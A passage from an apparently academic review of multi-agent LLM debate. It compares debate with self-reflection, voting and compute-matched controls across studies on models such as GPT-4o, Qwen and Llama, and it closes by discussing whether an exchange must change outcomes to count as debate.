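| Control run | What agents read after their initial answers | What a comparison with full debate measures |
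|---|---|---|
| Independent voting | Nothing, since they write only once | The later turns and the peer messages together |
| Self-reflection for the same number of turns | Their own earlier answers | The peer messages |
| Peers' answers without reasoning | Their own answers and their peers' | The peers' reasoning |
| Peers' reasoning about other questions | Their own answers and unrelated text | The relevance of the messages, as opposed to the extra text |

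Every control run has to reach its final answer by the same method as the debate. If the debaters vote, the agents that reflect alone have to vote too. Otherwise, any gain from voting will look like an effect of the peer messages.

A program can run several conditions from the same initial answers. Suppose A has answered 12. The program can then call A twice more, once with C's argument in the prompt and once without it. If A answers 15 both times, C's argument wasn't needed for the change. If A answers 15 only with C's argument, the argument is the more likely cause, although two calls can also differ by chance.

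### Five copies of GPT-4o reconsider

Hao and colleagues used this design with five copies of GPT-4o and 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. The copies initially disagreed on 1,048 questions, of which 1,040 have complete records, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each agent then answered again under three separate conditions. In one it saw only its own earlier answer, in another it saw its peers' answers as well, and in the third it saw its peers' answers and reasoning.

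The agent changed its answer in 1,923 of the 5,200 pairs (37%) when it reconsidered with no peer message to read. It kept its answer in the other 3,277, but in 960 of those (29%) it switched to a peer's answer after seeing only its peers' answers.

| What the agent did | Pairs | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed when reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
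| Kept its answer alone, but adopted a peer's answer on seeing it | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Adopted a peer's answer only when it also saw the reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |
| Changed in some other way | 143 | | | |
| Never changed | 1,687 | | | |

Without the self-reflection run, a researcher might have credited peers with all 2,436 changes that agents made after reading their peers' answers. In 1,342 of these pairs, the agent also changed its answer alone. Subtracting the 1,923 changes made alone from the 2,436 doesn't isolate the peers' effect. The difference is only 513, because in 581 pairs the agent changed its answer alone but kept it after seeing its peers' answers. In those 581 pairs, the peers may have reassured the agent, or the two calls may have differed by chance.

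Some of the 960 agents might have changed their answers by chance if asked again without peers. On a harder set of questions, identical calls to GPT-4o gave different answers in 22.4% of comparisons, even at temperature 0. The wording of the control also matters. On the same harder set, agents changed 8.8% of their answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. If a debate prompt uses "reconsider" and its control uses "answer again", part of the difference in their results comes from the instruction.

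The group results show how much the choice of control affects the conclusion:

| Condition | Group accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, one answer | 75.13% | 700 |
| Vote on the initial answers | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Self-reflection, then a vote | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Peers' answers only, then a vote | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Full debate, then a vote | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Full debate gains 2.2 points over a single agent and 1.1 points over a vote. It scores the same as self-reflection but uses 57% more tokens. Debate got 107 group answers right that self-reflection got wrong, and 107 wrong that self-reflection got right. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.59 to +0.59 points, so a small benefit or harm remains possible.

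On the questions where they had disagreed, individual agents did do better after full debate than after self-reflection, with an average accuracy of 45.9% compared with 42.2%. But more accurate agents don't always produce a more accurate vote, since one more right answer changes nothing if the majority is already right. Also, in 49% of the 1,811 cases where an agent was wrong and kept its answer when it reconsidered alone, it had no peer with the right answer to learn from. A majority had the right answer in only 11% of those cases.

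These rates don't carry over to other models, so each model needs its own control run. On the MMLU-Pro questions where copies of the same model disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when reconsidering alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Qwen3-Plus changed fewer, 48%, when it could see its peers' answers.

### Relevant and irrelevant messages

Self-reflection prompts are also shorter than debate prompts, and long prompts can confuse small models. Bertalanič and Fortuna therefore added a control in which agents read peers' reasoning about unrelated problems.

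On a set of hard arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-7B was right 25.6% of the time in a single attempt and 58.8% of the time when debating in a team. This gain does not show that debate itself helped, because agents that reconsidered alone reached 61.0%, and agents that read reasoning about unrelated problems reached 63.2%. The unrelated reasoning helped more than peers' reasoning about the same problem, though Bertalanič and Fortuna point out that it was still competent mathematics and may have passed on useful methods.

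For Ministral-3-8B, the extra control helps explain why debate failed. On the same kind of problem, its team scored 48.3% with self-reflection, 31.3% with unrelated messages and 20.7% with debate. Unrelated text alone lowered accuracy by 17 points, so much of the drop probably came from having more to read. Relevant messages lowered it by about another 11 points. With Llama-3.1-8B, the differences between debate and self-reflection were not statistically significant.

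The program cut each peer's reasoning to about 140 tokens, which may have removed the steps another agent needed to check. The results are therefore stronger evidence about debates with shortened messages than about debates in which agents read one another's full reasoning.

### Changes that come before the reasoning

A matched control can also show at what point an agent's answer changes. Batra and colleagues compared debates among three copies of a model with runs that used the same prompts without the peers' responses. For each response in which an agent had changed its answer, they then went back to the point where it had read the prompt but written nothing, and forced it to answer immediately.

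With Qwen3.5-9B, the forced answer matched the agent's eventual answer in 65.4% of the changes in debate and 22.3% of the changes in self-reflection. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma-4-E4B. So in many debates, the model was already set to choose its new answer before it wrote its reasons. For example, A may write a paragraph on the order of operations before it reaches 15, although it would have answered 15 right after reading C's message.

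The set of questions on which agents change their answers differs between the two conditions, which could distort the comparison. On questions where answers changed in both conditions, the average gap was still 40.9 points for Qwen, but only 15.6 for Llama.

An early change can still be a response to an argument. When Batra and colleagues showed Qwen only a peer's answer, its preference moved toward that answer by 0.59 logits. The peer's reasoning without the answer moved it by 1.31 logits, or 69% of the sum of the two effects. The same models gave identical text more weight when the prompt labelled it as their own, so they respond to more than a message's content.

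### More agreement, less independent evidence

In this experiment, debate raised group accuracy slightly above a vote on the initial answers. Accuracy rose by 1.2 points for both Qwen (from 88.0% to 89.2%) and Gemma, but Llama's gain of 0.5 points was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Compared with self-reflection, debate's gains for Qwen and Gemma were inconclusive. Llama did better in debate because reconsidering alone had made it worse.

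These figures cover only questions on which the program could read every agent's answer. Without that restriction, debate would have appeared to beat voting by about three points, because unreadable answers were most common in the initial round and would have counted against the vote.

Unanimous errors increased more clearly than accuracy did. All three Qwen agents agreed on a wrong answer on 6.6% of questions after self-reflection and 9.8% after debate. For Llama, the share rose from 11.8% to 19.2%, and for Gemma it rose by 3.6 percentage points. A user who trusts unanimous answers more than split ones would therefore see more wrong answers that look reliable after debate than after self-reflection.

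#### How many voters are three agents worth?

Agreement is good evidence only if the agents could have gone wrong separately. Suppose each agent scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let σ² be the variance of each score and ρ the correlation between any two agents' scores. The average score of n agents then has variance

σ²(1 + ρ(n − 1)) / n.

For independent agents, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent voters to which the group corresponds, as Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, also write it:

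effective voters = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)).

For three agents this is 3 / (1 + 2ρ), the formula that Batra and colleagues use. With ρ = 0.43, three agents count as 3 / 1.86, or about 1.6 effective voters. With ρ = 0.90, they count as 3 / 2.80, or about 1.07. These two values of ρ roughly reproduce the results for Llama after three rounds of self-reflection and three rounds of debate. Adding agents doesn't help much at such high correlations, because the number of effective voters cannot exceed 1/ρ. If ρ stays at 0.90, a thousand agents count as less than 1.12 effective voters.

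Agents that are always right together on some questions and always wrong together on others count as one voter, even if they are rarely wrong, so a low number doesn't mean that the group is usually wrong. Copies of a model tend to do well on the same questions, so their scores are correlated before they communicate. The useful comparison for debate is therefore self-reflection, not the ideal of three voters.

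### Debate against a vote on the initial answers

Choi and colleagues compared debate with a simpler control, a vote on the answers that five agents gave before reading one another's answers. In these debates, every agent reads the answers of all the others. The table shows average accuracy over seven sets of questions.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
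| Vote on the initial answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, two exchanges | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, three exchanges | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Debate, five exchanges | 70.5% | 67.6% |

On average, the vote was more accurate than every debate, and longer debates were less accurate than shorter ones. There were exceptions. When Choi and colleagues gave the Qwen agents different personas, such as a doctor and a psychologist, debate scored 84.2% on medical questions and voting scored 82.4%.

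In a mathematical model of the general pattern, an agent's belief is represented by points spread over the possible answers. Suppose agent A has three points for 15 and two for 12, so it answers 15 with probability 3/5. It then reads five answers, including its own, and adds one point for each. If the other agents hold the same beliefs as A, three of the five answers will be 15 on average. A then has six points out of ten for 15, and the probability is still 3/5. In a single run all five answers might be 12, which would lower the probability to 3/10, but over many runs the rises and falls cancel out. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale.

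The model's main weakness is that it counts answers and ignores arguments. C's explanation of the order of operations adds one point for 15, just as a bad argument for 12 adds one for 12. If agents could reliably recognize the better argument, their beliefs would drift toward the right answer. The theorem therefore can't establish that arguments have no effect. The experiments provide better evidence. In them, the agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round. If individual accuracy stays flat while the agents' errors become more alike, a vote after the debate will tend to be less accurate than one before it.

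Choi and colleagues also tried to steer debate toward correct answers. When the program preserved every correct answer as soon as an agent gave it, accuracy on formal logic after five exchanges rose from 50.0% to 68.3%. This method requires knowing the answers in advance, so a practical version steers agents toward the majority's answer instead. That version improved debate, but its best average accuracy was 76.3%, slightly below the 76.9% for voting without any exchange.

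*Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) shows theoretically that debate can converge on the majority's opinion when the models have similar abilities or give similar responses. If that opinion is a misconception the models share from their training data, debate is likely to converge on it. Three copies that have all learned to calculate from left to right would settle on 12. The debates of Batra and colleagues fit this pattern. Among groups that began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, 73% to 83% settled on the initial majority's answer.

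Neither result means that debate must fail. Estornell and Liu improved results on four common tests by making three changes to the procedure. Training can also help, as it did for the copies that Liu and colleagues trained on simulated debates.

### Does debate win at equal cost?

A vote on the initial answers uses fewer resources than the debate that follows them, which makes the comparison unfair only if the debate wins. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, argues that researchers who want to show that a debate is worth the resources it uses need a control that uses at least as many, while a control that does as well with no more resources is enough to show that it isn't. The smaller vote of Choi and colleagues is therefore a fair test when it beats debate. Batra and colleagues call their vote compute-matched, but it uses three answers, while the debate makes nine further calls. Their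 gain of 1.2 points therefore doesn't show that debate wins when both methods use equal resources.

Matching the cost takes more samples than one might expect, because debaters also have to read. Suppose K agents go through T rounds, counting the initial answers, and each agent reads its peers' messages from the previous round. Let r be the share of an ordinary call's tokens that belong to the response. In *PACE*, the number of independent samples with the same token cost is

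k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r.

With three agents, one exchange and r = 0.5, this gives 6 + 3 = 9, so a fair vote would use nine answers, not three.

Results at similar cost mostly favor voting or show no difference:

- Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran five copies of Llama-3.1-8B through two exchanges on MMLU-Pro. Debate scored 56.7% with about 19,600 tokens per question, and a vote over 16 samples scored 58.1% with about 14,000. The difference was within the range of chance.
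- *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models. Three agents that answered three times each were more accurate than one agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three of the four tasks. Against a vote over nine samples, the advantage disappeared.
- Nguyen and colleagues compared debate with self-consistency in 980 settings that varied the group size and the token limit. Self-consistency did at least as well in 93% of them. Debate was ahead by a statistically significant margin in only 0.5%.

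Nguyen and colleagues attribute the last result to how much room agents have left to think. Suppose an agent has 2,000 tokens for everything it reads and writes, and the question and other fixed text take up 300. A voter then has 1,700 tokens left for its answer, while a debater that also reads four 300-token messages has only 500. Consistent with this explanation, the gap almost disappeared when the token limit was generous.

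*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) comes closest to showing a general win for debate. It held open models to the same budget ceilings and found that debate "only slightly beats voting on average", with many wins and losses that cancel out. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports a clearer multi-agent advantage, but for the layered mixture-of-agents design, which outperformed debate, self-consistency and self-refinement.

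Debate might do better when each agent holds different evidence, because messages can then tell an agent something new. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a task in which five agents choose among four candidates. All of them see evidence that favors the wrong candidate, and each also sees a private part of the evidence for the right one. Debate was right 18.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a vote that used almost the same amount of compute, but guessing would have been right 25% of the time. Agents that read messages about other questions scored 24.8%, and a single agent with all the evidence scored 92.5%. Debate beat the vote mainly because the misleading evidence led the voters to the wrong candidate so consistently. Every agent mentioned all of its private evidence in only 6% of cases.

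### Which debates these results cover

| Study | Models | Agents | Exchanges after the initial answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | GPT-4o, with checks on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus | 5 | 1 |
| Bertalanič and Fortuna | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-3-8B | 10 | 2 |
| Batra and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-E4B | 3 | 3, or 12 for a subset |
| Choi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen2.5-32B on two tasks | 5 | 2, 3 or 5 |
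| Sajjadi Mohammadabadi | Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 2 |

Each of the main experiments uses copies of one model, and most of the models are small. The agents have no assigned sides and no judge, and nearly all the questions have short answers that a program can check. The evidence is therefore strongest for the procedure of Du and colleagues. It is much weaker for the two-sided design of Liang and colleagues, for teams of different models, and for debates meant to help a weaker judge.

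Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reexamined nine published studies covering a wider range of multi-agent systems. The studies reported a control with repeated samples for 123 comparisons in which the multi-agent system had beaten a single attempt. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared against that control. The proportion may be lower in the literature as a whole, because six of the nine studies were designed to scrutinize multi-agent methods.

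### Must an exchange change the outcome to count as debate?

Since peers often add so little, one might count an exchange as a debate only if it changes the outcome. When a paper reports that "multi-agent debate" improved accuracy, it attributes the gain to the debate. That is misleading if the agents would have done as well alone, or with messages about some other question. Delivering a message also doesn't guarantee that it has an effect, because a model can receive text and not use it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi distinguishes a design that lets one agent read another's output from a run in which a message gave the reader evidence it lacked. Supporters of an effect requirement could say that only the second should be called a debate.

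One reply is that agents can debate without benefiting from it. A parliament debates a bill even if no member changes their vote. Qian's committees argued over survey questions and mostly kept their answers, but few readers of the transcripts would deny that they debated.

There is also a practical objection to requiring that a system help before it counts as debate, and it seems to me decisive. The requirement would make the question "Does debate help?" pointless, because it would exclude every system that failed to help, and a review of the rest would find that debate always works.

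Requiring some change, good or bad, avoids that problem but doesn't specify what has to change. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, 960 agents adopted a peer's answer that they had not reached alone. Compared with self-reflection, full debate changed whether the group was right on 214 questions, but overall accuracy stayed exactly the same. The same run would therefore pass or fail depending on the measure. The result would also depend on the model and on the number of questions, since a small effect may only show up in a large sample. Ministral's debates would pass easily because they made the answers much worse. Most papers include no matched control, so a reviewer could not classify their systems.

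A requirement to show an effect is better applied to claims about results than to the definition of debate. The prompts and the rules about which agent reads what are enough to show that a team ran a debate. To claim that the debate raised accuracy, the team also needs to compare it with a self-reflection run of the same length. To claim that it was worth the tokens it used, the team needs to compare it with a vote that used at least as many.

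The requirement has some force against a system designed so that messages cannot matter, such as a program that shows every agent its peers' answers and orders it to disregard them. Messages travel in both directions, but no agent may take up another's argument or object to it. The system therefore already fails the requirement that agents be able to argue against each other, and a reviewer can exclude it from the prompts alone, without measuring any effect.
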